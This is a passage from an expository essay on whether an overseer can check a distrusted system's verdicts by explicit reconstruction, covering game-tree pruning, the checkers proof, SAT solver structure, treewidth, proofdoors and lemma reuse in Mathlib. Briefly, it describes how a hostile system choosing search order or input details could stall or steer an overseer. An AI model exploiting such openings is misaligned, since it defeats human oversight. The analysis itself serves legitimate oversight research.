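Real programs come close to the minimum. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) gives previously published figures for four chess programs. Zugzwang's trees were within a factor of 1.2 of the minimal size, Phoenix's within 1.4, Hitech's within 1.5 and Belle's within 2.2. Plaat and colleagues also tested programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In positions where a good enough move let the program skip the remaining moves, the first move it tried was good enough more than 90% of the time in most of the tree, though the figure for the Othello program fell to about 75% near the leaves.

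Plaat and colleagues thought such figures made programs look better than they were. At odd depths, most of the last level consists of positions where the program has to examine every move anyway, so bad ordering does little harm. The minimum tree size usually used for comparison is also too large, because it counts the first adequate refutation even when another would have needed a smaller subtree. In shallow checkers searches, it was four to five times the true minimum, although in chess the difference was only 16%. Even a factor of five is small compared with the reduction from 2.25 trillion leaves to three million.

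Programs use several kinds of hints to decide which moves to try first. Marsland describes trying captures first, starting with those that take the most valuable piece, and keeping tables of moves that have refuted other lines. Programs also search to a shallow depth, note the best moves, and try those first in the next, deeper search. These shallow searches depend on an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead. Programmers either tune this function by hand or train it.

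So the explicit search depends on the kind of intuition it was meant to replace. Perfect ordering would make this dependence complete, since a program that always ranked the best move first could play well without searching. It would still need the search to convince someone who didn't trust it, such as an overseer.

The order of the branches affects how long a completed alpha-beta search takes but not its result. An overseer can therefore let a system she distrusts choose the order. If the system has good intuition, she finishes sooner. If it is incompetent or hostile, it may waste her time, in the worst case by making her examine the whole tree, and this could prevent her from reaching a verdict. It still can't change the result of a finished search, but that protects her only if she treats an unfinished search as no result. If she approves whatever she has failed to refute by the deadline,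 the order of the branches can determine what she approves.

Intuition does more damage when it supplies the leaf scores. A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and evaluates the positions there. Marsland gives an example in which Black's queen is lost whatever Black does, but Black can sacrifice pawns to delay the capture beyond the depth of the search. A program that searches eight moves ahead may score the position as if giving up four pawns had saved the queen. Alpha-beta pruning reproduces this mistake because it is guaranteed to give the same answer as a search of the full tree with the same leaf scores. An overseer who accepts bad leaf judgments has the same problem, since pruning does not correct them.

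Intuition can also decide which branches to drop. Forward pruning discards moves that look unpromising without refuting them. Marsland calls most such methods unreliable because they may discard the key move, but he sees their appeal, since they might shrink the tree below the minimal size. Programs that search selectively have improved greatly since then. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues describe in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* how neural networks helped search programs reach superhuman play. But such programs win without proving that the moves they ignored were bad. When a search covers less than the minimal tree, an overseer has to trust that at least some of the omitted moves didn't matter.

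### What it took to solve checkers

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proves by explicit search that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The proof solves the game only in what the paper calls the weak sense. It gives a strategy for securing at least a draw from the starting position, but not the correct result for every position that could arise.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Researchers worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the start until each line of play reached one of these known positions. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, or one in five million of the total.

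The openings are an example of how much the proof could leave out. There are about 300 ways to play the first three moves, but more than 100 are duplicates, and alpha-beta reasoning removed all but 19 of the rest. For 11 of those, the team only needed to show that Black couldn't win, so they didn't have to determine whether White could.

Intuition guided the search throughout. The team started it with a line of play from the checkers literature and used Chinook, a champion-level program, to estimate how good each position was. At first the search treated sufficiently high estimates as wins and sufficiently low ones as losses, and built a provisional proof from them. It then raised the threshold and filled in the places where the proof no longer held, repeating this until only proven results counted. A bad estimate could misdirect the search for a while, but the final result doesn't depend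 on the estimates.

Schaeffer and colleagues needed the table of endgame results as well as pruning to make the search feasible. For an optimistic case with eight choices per position, 47 non-capturing moves, and perfect alpha-beta pruning, they put the number of positions to search at 8^(47/2). That is about 2 × 10^21, though the paper gives it as 10^24. Either figure exceeds the number of positions in the game, because a tree counts a position again each time a different sequence of moves leads to it.

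Checkers also provides a measured example of the gap between learning to judge a game and working out the proof explicitly. Grandmasters had correctly believed for decades that the game was a draw. Confirming it took a project that began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. The stored part of the proof has about ten million positions, and each summarizes a further search of about ten million more. At one minute per stored position, a person would need around 80 working years to read them. In a news report by Kenneth Chang, Schaeffer calls the result a computational proof and certainly not a formal mathematical one.

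A sceptic can test the proof without reading all of it by picking any line of play. Where the stored tree ends, the program works out the continuation in about two minutes. Chess has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time.

### How people prune

People can't search every branch either. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that alpha-beta pruning describes how people play chess, though early chess programmers, including Turing and Shannon, didn't notice it (quoted in *Alpha Beta*, ChessProgramming.org). He is probably right that players stop analysing a move once they see a refutation. But experiments on planning suggest that people also drop branches they haven't refuted.

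In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), participants moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box offered two moves, each with a known gain or loss, and participants had to plan sequences of two to eight moves. Some moves carried a large loss but led to a large gain. Participants tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as they came to the large loss. For one group this did not reduce winnings, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. The other two groups kept doing it even though it reduced their winnings.

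Participants could overcome the habit when the problem was small. With three moves to plan, they would accept a large loss to reach the gain that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss. A model in which people looked all the way ahead predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which included pruning and a learned attraction to boxes that had usually paid well, predicted 91%.

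The review by Kuperwajs and colleagues describes other shortcuts. People split a task into subtasks, and they may plan a few steps ahead, then rely on habit to judge what lies beyond. When participants in a fast-moving game traced a path through scrolling disks, they preferred to shorten how far they looked ahead rather than calculate less precisely.

These habits make planning manageable, but unlike alpha-beta pruning, they don't guarantee the same answer as a full search. If an expert writes down only the lines she considered, an overseer can't tell whether she refuted the others or dismissed them on intuition. A short written argument may therefore omit branches that would change its conclusion. The expert can fix this by adding a refutation of each branch she dropped, but in a tree with the structure of a game, the complete argument will then be at least as large as the minimal tree.

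## Locality, sparse dependence and the instances met in practice

Pruning saves work by leaving branches out. An overseer can also keep every branch and save work by handling the parts of a question separately, if the parts depend little on each other. If the third premise of the blowup argument is right, she can't do this, because every part depends on every other.

Few real systems are that entangled. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described systems that are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions within the parts are much stronger than interactions between them. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach almost the same temperature within hours, while the rooms can differ for days. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature can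 therefore ignore the other rooms over the next hour, and needs only the average temperature of each room over the next week. Simon thought many complex systems in nature and society have this form, partly because systems assembled from stable parts can evolve much faster.

### Sparse dependence, locality and treewidth

A question has *sparse dependence* if each of its parts interacts directly with only a few others. It has *locality*, a stronger property, if the parts form neighbourhoods and working on the next one requires only a small summary of the last. In Simon's building, the summary is the average temperature of a room.

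Random 3-SAT puzzles have the first property without the second. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the hardest ones, most switches appear in about 12.75 rules each. A typical switch therefore shares a rule with only about 25 others, even if the puzzle has a million switches. But however one groups the switches, many connections cross between groups. Similarly, each clause of a contract may refer to only two or three others, but an overseer can't conclude from that alone that the review will be short.

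The chain of rules used earlier ("switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off", and so on) is about the simplest local puzzle. To count its good settings, a person can go down the line remembering only two totals for the switches so far, one for the settings in which the latest switch is on and one for those in which it is off. The totals start at 1 and 1. The next switch can be on only if the latest one is on, but it can be off in either case, so the totals become 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, and after 100 switches 1 and 100, which add up to the right answer, 101.

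Treewidth measures how far a problem departs from this ideal. The problem can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each factor and a line between any two factors that interact directly. Overlapping groups that together cover all the factors are then arranged in a tree, so that every interacting pair shares some group and the groups containing any given factor are connected. The treewidth is one less than the smallest possible size of the largest group across all such arrangements. A graph that is itself a tree has treewidth 1. If 100 factors all interact directly with one another, they must all share one group, so the treewidth is 99.

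Suppose a verdict depends on 100 yes-or-no factors, which have 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations. With a treewidth of 5, about 100 groups of at most six factors cover the whole question. For each group, the overseer goes through at most 2^6 = 64 settings of its factors and records the best result so far for each setting of the factors it shares with the next group. This takes about 100 × 2^6 = 6,400 steps in total. For n factors and treewidth w, the number of steps is about n × 2^(w+1).

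| Treewidth of 100 factors | Steps | Working time at one minute per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 6,400 | under 3 weeks |
| 10 | 205,000 | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 210 million | 1,750 years |
| 99 (all interact) | 10^30 | 10^25 years |

The running time is still exponential, but in the treewidth instead of the number of factors. If the new clauses in a contract are no more interdependent than the old ones, doubling its length only doubles the work. A few clauses that affect everything else, such as a definition used throughout the document, are also manageable, since each adds at most one to the treewidth. Pruning couldn't shorten the calculation of a transit system's total cost, but if the items don't affect each other's prices, one pass with a running total is enough.

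### How solvers handle industrial puzzles

The best-studied test of whether real problems have such structure comes from SAT solvers, which are programs that solve switch puzzles. Engineers translate questions about circuits, software and schedules into these puzzles. The general problem is NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard), but *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that solvers easily handle industrial puzzles with tens of millions of switches and rules. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since Vardi (2010) pointed out that some puzzles with only a few hundred switches were too hard for every solver then in existence. Malik and Zhang (2009) attribute the success of solvers to the "non-adversarial nature of practical instances", meaning that nobody designed those puzzles to be hard.

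Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose a puzzle includes the rules "1 is off or 2 is on", "1 is off or 3 is on" and "2 is off or 3 is off". The solver has already chosen settings for twenty other switches, and it now turns on switch 1. The first two rules force switches 2 and 3 on, which breaks the third rule. A simple backtracking program would turn switch 1 off and continue, but it might try switch 1 again each time it changed one of the twenty earlier switches, reaching the same dead end up to about a million times. A conflict-driven solver works out what caused the dead end. None of the twenty earlier switches contributed to it, so the solver adds the rule "1 is off" to the puzzle and never turns switch 1 on again. In larger puzzles, a learned rule usually involves several switches.

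Each learned rule follows from earlier rules by resolution. For example, "1 is off or 2 is on" and "2 is off or 3 is off" together imply "1 is off or 3 is off". If the puzzle has no solution, the learned rules form a proof of this, which another program can check. Solvers therefore produce explicit reconstructions of a sort, though these are often far too long for a person to read. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) note in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that no solver of this kind can finish in less time than it takes to write the shortest resolution proof.

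Some short puzzles have only very long resolution proofs. In one, there are eleven pigeons and ten holes, with a true-or-false variable for each pairing of a pigeon and a hole. The rules require every pigeon to have a hole and forbid two pigeons from sharing one. This is impossible because there are more pigeons than holes, but resolution has no step that expresses this. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, cites a 1985 theorem by Haken that resolution proofs for such puzzles grow exponentially with the number of holes. An overseer who accepts counting as a leaf judgment can settle the question in one line, so the exponential length comes from the choice of permitted steps.

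Factoring is different, because nobody knows of a better kind of step. A puzzle can describe a multiplication circuit so that solving it means finding two numbers with a given product. Buss lists such puzzles among those whose solutions researchers believe are hard to find. Locality helps little here, since a digit in the middle of a product depends on many digits of both factors.

### What explains the solvers' success

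Researchers have proposed several measures of structure to explain why industrial puzzles are easier than the worst case. One is treewidth. Another is the size of the smallest *backdoor*, a set of switches that makes the rest of the puzzle easy once they have settings. If a puzzle has a million switches and a backdoor of only 20, a solver can try all 2^20 settings of the backdoor and work out the consequences of each by simple propagation. (This describes a strong backdoor. A weak one only needs some setting that leads to a solution.)

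A third measure is *community structure*. A puzzle has good community structure if its switches fall into groups with many connections inside them and few between them, much like Simon's rooms. The usual score for this is modularity, which is the sum over all groups of

(share of connections inside the group) − (group's share of all connection ends)².

The squared term corrects for the connections that would fall inside the group by chance. Ten equal groups with no connections between them score 10 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.9. Ansótegui and colleagues found that most industrial puzzles score high on modularity, while random ones score low.

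Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, compared these measures on about 7,000 puzzles, using statistical models to predict the logarithm of a leading solver's running time. The table gives each model's adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in that logarithm that the model accounts for. The first column covers industrial puzzles from many sources, and the second covers puzzles generated by a single program that searches software for bugs.

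| Measures in the model | Industrial, many sources | Single source |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of switches and rules | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Size and community structure | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Size and treewidth | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Size and backdoors | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Best combination of five | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The backdoors here are a variant suited to solvers that learn rules and restart. The figures are only roughly comparable because the team could not calculate every measure for every puzzle. For example, they calculated the backdoor measure for only 420 of the 1,238 industrial puzzles.

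Even the best combination leaves most of the variation among mixed industrial puzzles unexplained. The figures are much higher for puzzles from a single source, but size alone already gives 0.84 there, so the structural measures add little. Industrial puzzles do have more structure than random ones, with an average modularity of 0.75 compared with 0.14, but these measures don't help much in predicting which industrial puzzles will be quick to solve.

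Treewidth is an especially weak explanation. In industrial puzzles, the team's upper bound on treewidth averaged about a third of the number of switches. For a puzzle with 10,000 switches, the bound would be more than 3,000, and no computer can go through 2^3,000 settings. The true treewidth may be lower than the bound, but a solver that finishes such a puzzle quickly is probably not relying on low treewidth.

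Li and colleagues later measured communities within communities. Like Simon, they assumed that systems built by people tend to be modular and hierarchical, and they expected puzzles describing such systems to have the same structure. Their model predicted running time with an R² of 0.83 on 10,869 puzzles. That isn't directly comparable with 0.29, because the puzzles, the solver and the number of measures all differ. Zulkoski and colleagues also mention that an earlier study with higher figures had pooled industrial, crafted and random puzzles. A model can do well on a pooled set just by distinguishing the types.

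Mull and colleagues proved that good community structure doesn't guarantee that a puzzle is easy. They start with any hard puzzle and add a new switch x, along with the rule "x or y or z" for every pair of other switches y and z. This connects all the switches to each other, but turning x on satisfies every new rule, so the puzzle is as hard as before. They then make many copies, each with its own switches. With 100 copies, the modularity is at least 0.99, yet the combined puzzle has a solution only if the original does. A fast method for all highly modular puzzles would therefore give a fast method for all puzzles.

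This is a worst-case result, and real puzzles don't consist of 100 copies of the same thing. But Mull and colleagues also studied random puzzles from a model that other researchers designed to imitate industrial ones. They proved that such puzzles almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs when they have no solution and relatively few communities, even if their modularity is high. So a puzzle can divide neatly into groups and still be hard, either because the groups are hard or because the few connections between them matter a great deal.

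### Scaling tests on hardware puzzles

The 2017 figures are for puzzles of fixed size, but the blowup argument is about how solving time grows with puzzle size. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this growth directly in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*. They took 766 hardware-checking problems, in which the task is to determine whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state after K steps. The puzzle for K steps contains roughly K copies of the circuit, with the output of each copy feeding into the next. For each problem, they generated puzzles for K from 1 to 100 and fitted curves to the solving times.

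| Growth of solving time | Solver that learns from dead ends | Solver without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial but faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Too few data points | 17 | 89 |

The labels describe which curve fitted best over the range tested. They don't prove anything about larger K, but they are the most direct evidence here on how often exponential growth occurs in practice. Solving time grew exponentially in about a fifth of these problems and linearly in more than two fifths. All the problems came from the same benchmark suite, and there was no obvious difference in form between the easy and hard ones. In one problem, solving time grew linearly for even K and exponentially for odd K, which Zhang and colleagues could not explain.

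Modularity was high in both the linear and the exponential groups, so it did not distinguish them. Treewidth did not either. Because the copies of the circuit form a chain, treewidth stays about the same as K grows, and a method that worked along the chain would take time linear in K for all these circuits. The growth with K in the exponential cases therefore came from the solver's method. But working along the chain might still be impractical. If 1,000 memory cells connect one copy to the next, a table with an entry for every combination of their values needs 2^1,000 entries at each step, which is infeasible even though the total time is linear in K. This may also be why Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, describe such puzzles as having large width while Zhang and colleagues call it small.

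Singh and colleagues propose a different explanation, the *proofdoor*. It divides a puzzle with no solution into successive chunks, with a summary after each. The summary contains the information from earlier chunks that is needed to show, together with the later chunks, that no solution exists. It mentions only switches that the earlier and later chunks share. A full table of combinations records much more. For example, two circuits that should compute the same thing might share a thousand wires, but if the only relevant fact is that corresponding wires carry equal values, a short list of equalities is enough.

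Suppose a puzzle with n switches has k chunks, each summary has at most c rules, and each rule in a summary depends on at most s rules from the previous one. Let w be the largest pathwidth of any chunk, where pathwidth is a version of treewidth with the groups arranged in a line. Singh and colleagues prove that the puzzle then has a resolution proof of a size at most proportional to

n × 3^(w+s) × k × c.

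Only w and s appear in the exponent. If both are small, the proof stays short however many chunks there are.

The main example is a check that two circuits for adding decimal numbers give the same result for a + b and b + a. The combined puzzle has large pathwidth, but it has a short proof that goes through both circuits in parallel. The proof first shows that both circuits select the same number as the larger, then that they shift the smaller number by the same amount, and so on until it shows that the outputs agree.

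The size of a summary can depend heavily on where the puzzle is cut. For puzzles that compare two arithmetic circuits, Singh and colleagues prove that some natural cuts require a summary of at least 2^n rules, where n is now the number of digits in each input. One such cut separates a whole multiplier from the rest of the puzzle. For the claim that xy = yx with 64-digit binary numbers, this would take more than 10^19 rules. But the same claim has a short proof that works through both multipliers together, a few columns at a time. So although multiplication circuits make factoring hard, it is easy to reason about whether two of them agree. An overseer who tried to understand one multiplier completely before turning to the other would face an exponential blowup that she could avoid by comparing them piece by piece.

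Zhang and colleagues tested whether real solvers use such summaries. They computed summaries for some of the hardware puzzles and checked whether the solver's learned rules did the same work, chunk by chunk and in the right order. Using one method of computing summaries, they completed this check for 133 problems with linear growth, of which 102 passed, and 18 with exponential growth, of which 7 passed. The summaries usually stayed about the same size along the chain in the linear cases but grew exponentially in most of the exponential ones.

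This is promising, but the evidence is one-sided. The check timed out for 53 of the 71 exponential problems that reached this stage, so the contrast is based on few cases. The team also looked at only three of the many possible summaries for each cut, and another might have been small. Vijay Ganesh, who co-invented proofdoors, is an author of both papers, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test.

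### Small changes to an instance

Hard instances can depend on exact numbers, so that slight measurement errors make them easy. The clearest proof concerns the simplex method, a standard way of finding the cheapest plan that meets a list of numerical requirements. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which a version of this method takes exponentially many steps, although the method had been fast in practice for decades. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this speed with *smoothed analysis*. The analyst starts with the worst problem an opponent can find, adds a little random noise to its numbers, and averages the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng proved that for a version of the simplex method this average is polynomial in the size of the problem and in one divided by the amount of noise.

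*Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) treats grading a method by its worst input as a modelling choice. Another choice is smoothed analysis, which adds small random noise to inputs, and it suits some oversight questions better than others. The passenger forecasts in a comparison of transit plans already contain errors that nobody chose, so a hard case that depends on their exact values is unlikely. Smoothed analysis fits a contract less well, because its wording has no random noise and changing "may" to "shall" is not a small change. It also doesn't fit when the system being checked can choose every detail of the input, since no later noise will disrupt a hard case the system has chosen.

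Easy instances can also become much harder to solve when they are written differently. Zhang and colleagues took hardware puzzles from the linear group and shuffled the order of the rules and of the switches within each rule. They also swapped "on" and "off" for about one switch in a hundred. These changes don't affect whether a solution exists, yet average solving time rose by 738%. They could compute summaries at enough depths for 184 of the shuffled problems. The size of the summaries still grew linearly in 27.7% of these and exponentially in another 27.7%, while the rest fitted neither pattern well.

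The solver had apparently been using the order in which engineers' tools write out a circuit to choose where to search next. A person reading a contract is similarly helped when related clauses are next to each other. Someone who scatters them makes the review longer without changing the contract's meaning, although a reader who notices can try to regroup them.

### Recognising objects from small patches

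A neural network can often identify what is in a photograph from small patches alone. People feel that they recognise a dog from the whole picture, which makes perception seem a good candidate for the third premise. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge tested a network, BagNet, that processed only square patches 33 pixels wide from photographs 224 pixels wide. It scored each patch for each of 1,000 categories and averaged the scores, ignoring where in the photograph each patch came from. The correct category was among its top five 87.6% of the time. With patches 17 pixels wide, it did about as well as AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012.

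So on this benchmark, a classification that seemed to depend on the whole image was close to a sum of scores for individual patches. An overseer could see which patches counted towards "dog" and by how much. But a deep network still produced each patch's score, so BagNet split one learned evaluation into many smaller ones and did not replace any of them with written reasons.

Later work suggests the result is more a fact about the benchmark than about vision. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, also in 2019, showed altered images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin texture, to people and networks. People mostly answered "cat", while the standard networks of the time mostly answered "elephant". Networks that relied on texture could do well on ordinary photographs, where texture and shape nearly always agree. Much larger networks, trained on far more images, have since moved closer to the human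 preference for shape. Shape depends on how distant parts of an image fit together, which an average over small patches ignores. An easy decomposition that works on ordinary cases may therefore fail on the unusual ones that an overseer worries about most.

### Identifying structure in advance

The third premise is false for many real problems, but so far nobody has a reliable general test for identifying them. Such a test would help an overseer decide whether to attempt an explicit reconstruction. Zulkoski and colleagues observe that many of the proposed measures take longer to compute than the puzzle takes to solve. Singh and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a puzzle has a proofdoor within given limits, even when someone has already divided the puzzle into chunks.

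They also prove that no program can correctly decide, for every recipe for generating puzzles, whether the puzzles' proofs will stay short. The argument uses a recipe that runs another program for t steps. If that program hasn't stopped by then, the recipe produces a trivial contradiction. If it has, the recipe produces a pigeonhole puzzle of size t. The proofs stay short only if the program never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program stops.

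These general results don't settle what one can find out about a particular puzzle. If someone produces a set of groups that proves the treewidth is at most 5, the overseer can check it quickly and then has a firm limit on the work. If nobody finds such a set, she has learned very little, because one may still exist. In practice she can start the reconstruction with a time limit and see how far she gets, as engineers do with solvers.

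A switch puzzle lists all its rules, so anyone can see which switches interact directly, but someone reviewing a lease or a transit plan has no such list and must first judge which parts affect which others. If a reviewer misses a connection between a lease's termination clause and a guarantee in an appendix, the lease will look more decomposable than it is, and the review will be shorter and may reach the wrong verdict.

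## Reusing results: proofs with and without lemmas

The fourth premise of the blowup argument is that the overseer must answer a subquestion again every time it comes up in the tree. The more often subquestions repeat, the more work she can save by storing their answers and citing them.

*Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) gives a small example. Seven steps lead from a known fact A to a claim B, and the conclusion is "(B and B) and (B and B)". Deriving B afresh for each of the four copies takes 28 steps, and joining them takes three more, for a total of 31. Deriving B once, joining it to itself and then joining the result to itself takes nine. If the conclusion doubles twenty times instead of twice, the totals are 8,388,607 and 27.

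The longer proof, without lemmas, can be drawn as a tree, and the shorter one, with lemmas, as a *shared graph*, in which several later steps can point to the same earlier step. Both contain the same reasoning, but the tree can be exponentially larger.

Sharing answers has two risks for an overseer. Two questions with the same wording may have different answers, for instance if "does this clause bind the tenant?" comes up under two leases. And a mistake in a stored answer affects every argument that cites it. She should therefore check stored answers more carefully than others, which is practical because she checks each one only once.

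### Lemmas and cut elimination

Mathematicians call a stored result of this kind a lemma. Lemmas can save more work than a lookup table because they are usually general. Suppose that in a long row of dominoes, domino 0 falls, and whenever one domino falls, so does the next. Without a rule of mathematical induction, showing that domino 1,048,576 falls takes 1,048,576 steps. A lookup table doesn't help, because each step is about a different domino. But two steps are enough to prove a lemma that whenever a domino falls, so does the one two places further on. Using this lemma twice proves another for four places, and each further lemma doubles the distance. The twentieth lemma covers the whole distance, and the complete argument has 41 steps.

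In the logician Gerhard Gentzen's formal system for standard first-order logic, the rule that lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it is called the *cut*. Gentzen proved in 1935 that any proof with cuts can be turned into one without them, so lemmas are never strictly necessary. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes the procedure, which replaces a cut on a compound claim with cuts on its parts until no cuts remain. For example, it replaces a lemma "P and Q" with separate lemmas for P and for Q. If the original proof used a lemma several times, the new one may contain several copies of the lemma's proof.

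Apart from substituted terms, every statement in a cut-free proof is a piece of the premises or the conclusion. An overseer might want this because the proof uses no concepts that weren't already in the question.

According to Aryal, Richard Statman (1979) and Vladimir Orevkov (1982) showed that removing the cuts from a proof can lengthen it beyond any tower of exponentials of fixed height. For an original proof of length n, a tower of height three is 2^(2^(2^n)). The domino example shows how such growth can arise. Its twenty lemmas save one exponential. A more general lemma is that if jumps of length m work, so do jumps of length 2m. With a lemma about repeating that doubling, a proof can reach a distance of 2^(2^k) in roughly k steps, and each further level of lemmas about lemmas adds another exponential.

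### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos looked for concrete cases of this growth. Aryal describes his paper *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), in which a derivation with a handful of lemmas fits on a few pages, while the cut-free version would not fit in the physical universe. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), Boolos gave an example where even lemmas are not enough unless they use a new concept. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, state it in full. Written with ordinary numbers, its five premises are:

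- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- The number 1 has property D.
- If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. This is obviously true, since D passes from each number to the next. But f grows extremely fast. While f(1, y) is only 2y, f(2, y) is 2^y and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos, so f(3, 4) = 65,536. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

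Applying the last premise over and over would take f(5, 5) − 1 steps. Boolos showed that every derivation in a standard system of first-order logic has at least f(4, 4) symbols. The proof is short in second-order logic, which can make statements about all properties of objects as well as all objects, while first-order logic can make them only about all objects.

Call a property *inductive* if 1 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Call a number *reachable* if it has every inductive property. D is inductive, so every reachable number has D. To finish the proof, we need to show that f(5, 5) is reachable.

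We call row x safe if f(x, y) is reachable whenever y is. Row 1 is safe because it starts at 2, which is reachable, and each later value is two more than the last. The lemma is that if row x is safe, then so is row x + 1. Row x + 1 also starts at 2, and if f(x + 1, y) is reachable, then so is the next value, f(x, f(x + 1, y)), because row x is assumed safe. Therefore "f(x + 1, y) is reachable" is an inductive property of y, so every reachable y has it and row x + 1 is safe. Using the lemma four times shows that row 5 is safe. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is too, which completes the proof.

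According to *Boolos Curious Inference*, the second-order derivation takes a page or two, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL quickly verified a version with fourteen lemmas. Finding the proof was harder. Benzmüller and colleagues report that in 2022 no automated prover for higher-order logic could solve the problem unaided. Once people supplied two definitions much like those above, several provers succeeded, and one called E found all the necessary lemmas itself. In a later version by Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025), a person still had to supply one or two definitions. For these programs, the concept was the hard part. (A language model might do better simply because it has read Boolos.)

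Boolos's example shows how much a concept can shorten a proof, but he built his function to grow this fast, so the example isn't evidence of the typical reduction.

### What happens when library proofs are expanded

The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof it formalises. N. G. de Bruijn, who designed an early language for checking proofs, thought the factor might be 10 or 20 but observed that it stayed roughly constant through a book. Freek Wiedijk measured a few texts in 2000 and found a factor of about four after compressing the files. So writing out every step for a machine lengthens a textbook by a moderate factor, provided that later chapters can cite earlier ones.

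In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) studied about 464,000 definitions and theorems in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean. They calculated how long each would be if every reference were replaced by the full text behind it, down to Lean's core vocabulary. The longest would be about 10^104 symbols. Expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of references, and there are up to about 300 layers. The median length as written hardly changes, staying at roughly 50 to 120 words and symbols at most depths.

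How much a proof grows depends on what one expands. The table compares this result with figures from Aryal and from *Lean-auto* (2025), which describes a tool for passing Lean problems to automated provers.

| What is expanded | Source | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims inside one Mathlib proof | Aryal | Sharing could halve only 2.1% of proofs, but a few grow by a factor of 2^300 to 2^450 |
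| A project's own lemmas | Aryal | About 2.1 times for the median Mathlib project |
| A small set of definitions in 512 problems | *Lean-auto* | 5.8 times on average |
| Nearly all definitions in the same problems | *Lean-auto* | 1.2 million times on average |
| All references, down to Lean's core | Aksenov and colleagues | Up to 10^104 symbols |

The figure of 1.2 million is probably too low, because 202 of the 512 problems failed and the tests had limits on time and memory. The small and large numbers in the table are compatible, because a single layer of lemmas may only halve the length of an argument, but 300 such layers reduce it by a factor of 2^300, or about 10^90. Someone who examines one proof at a time can therefore easily conclude that lemmas only keep things tidy. Indeed, Aryal found that 74% of the intermediate claims inside Mathlib proofs are used only once, so they organise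 the proof without shortening it.

With sharing, Mathlib has about 2.4 million lines (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026, *Lean Census*). At one minute per line, a person could read it all in about 20 working years, and any one theorem depends on only part of it. Its arguments would be impossibly long as trees, but people wrote and reviewed them as shared graphs. This is strong evidence against the fourth premise, at least for mathematics.

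The figure of 10^104 is the size of one expansion, though, and someone might find a much shorter proof from the same starting point. One abbreviation in Mathlib expands from seven words and symbols to 10^48, but nobody would need to read all of them to be convinced of it. Boolos proved that his conclusion has no short first-order derivation, but Aksenov and colleagues prove nothing comparable about Mathlib.

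Mathlib is also a selective sample, since mathematicians prefer subjects in which definitions help. Aksenov and colleagues argue that most of formal mathematics is not like this. For example, they expect the shortest proof that a typical large switch puzzle has no solution to be exponentially long, whatever definitions one introduces. (They say that much shorter proofs would contradict P ≠ NP, but their existence alone would not, because they could still be hard to find.) Contracts and transit plans are probably more like Mathlib, because their writers also rely on defined terms, standard forms and earlier results.

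An AI system writing the reconstruction may not reuse results as well as people do. Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-generated Lean libraries with three human-written ones, including Mathlib. The AI-generated proofs contained 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem that no other proof could cite, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written libraries. Aryal analysed 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics. Naming repeated pieces shortened the proofs in these projects by 31% of the possible amount, compared with 73% for Mathlib. Without the proofs that call automated tactics, the figures were 55% and 86%.

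The purpose of the proofs may explain some of this. Asher and Pellegrino point out that Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs also has many intermediate claims per theorem. Aryal's measure counts only exact repetition, so it misses general lemmas like the ones about dominoes. Most of these proofs could not have been shortened much anyway, so the waste in them makes a reconstruction somewhat longer but not exponentially long.

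### Concepts that come from experience

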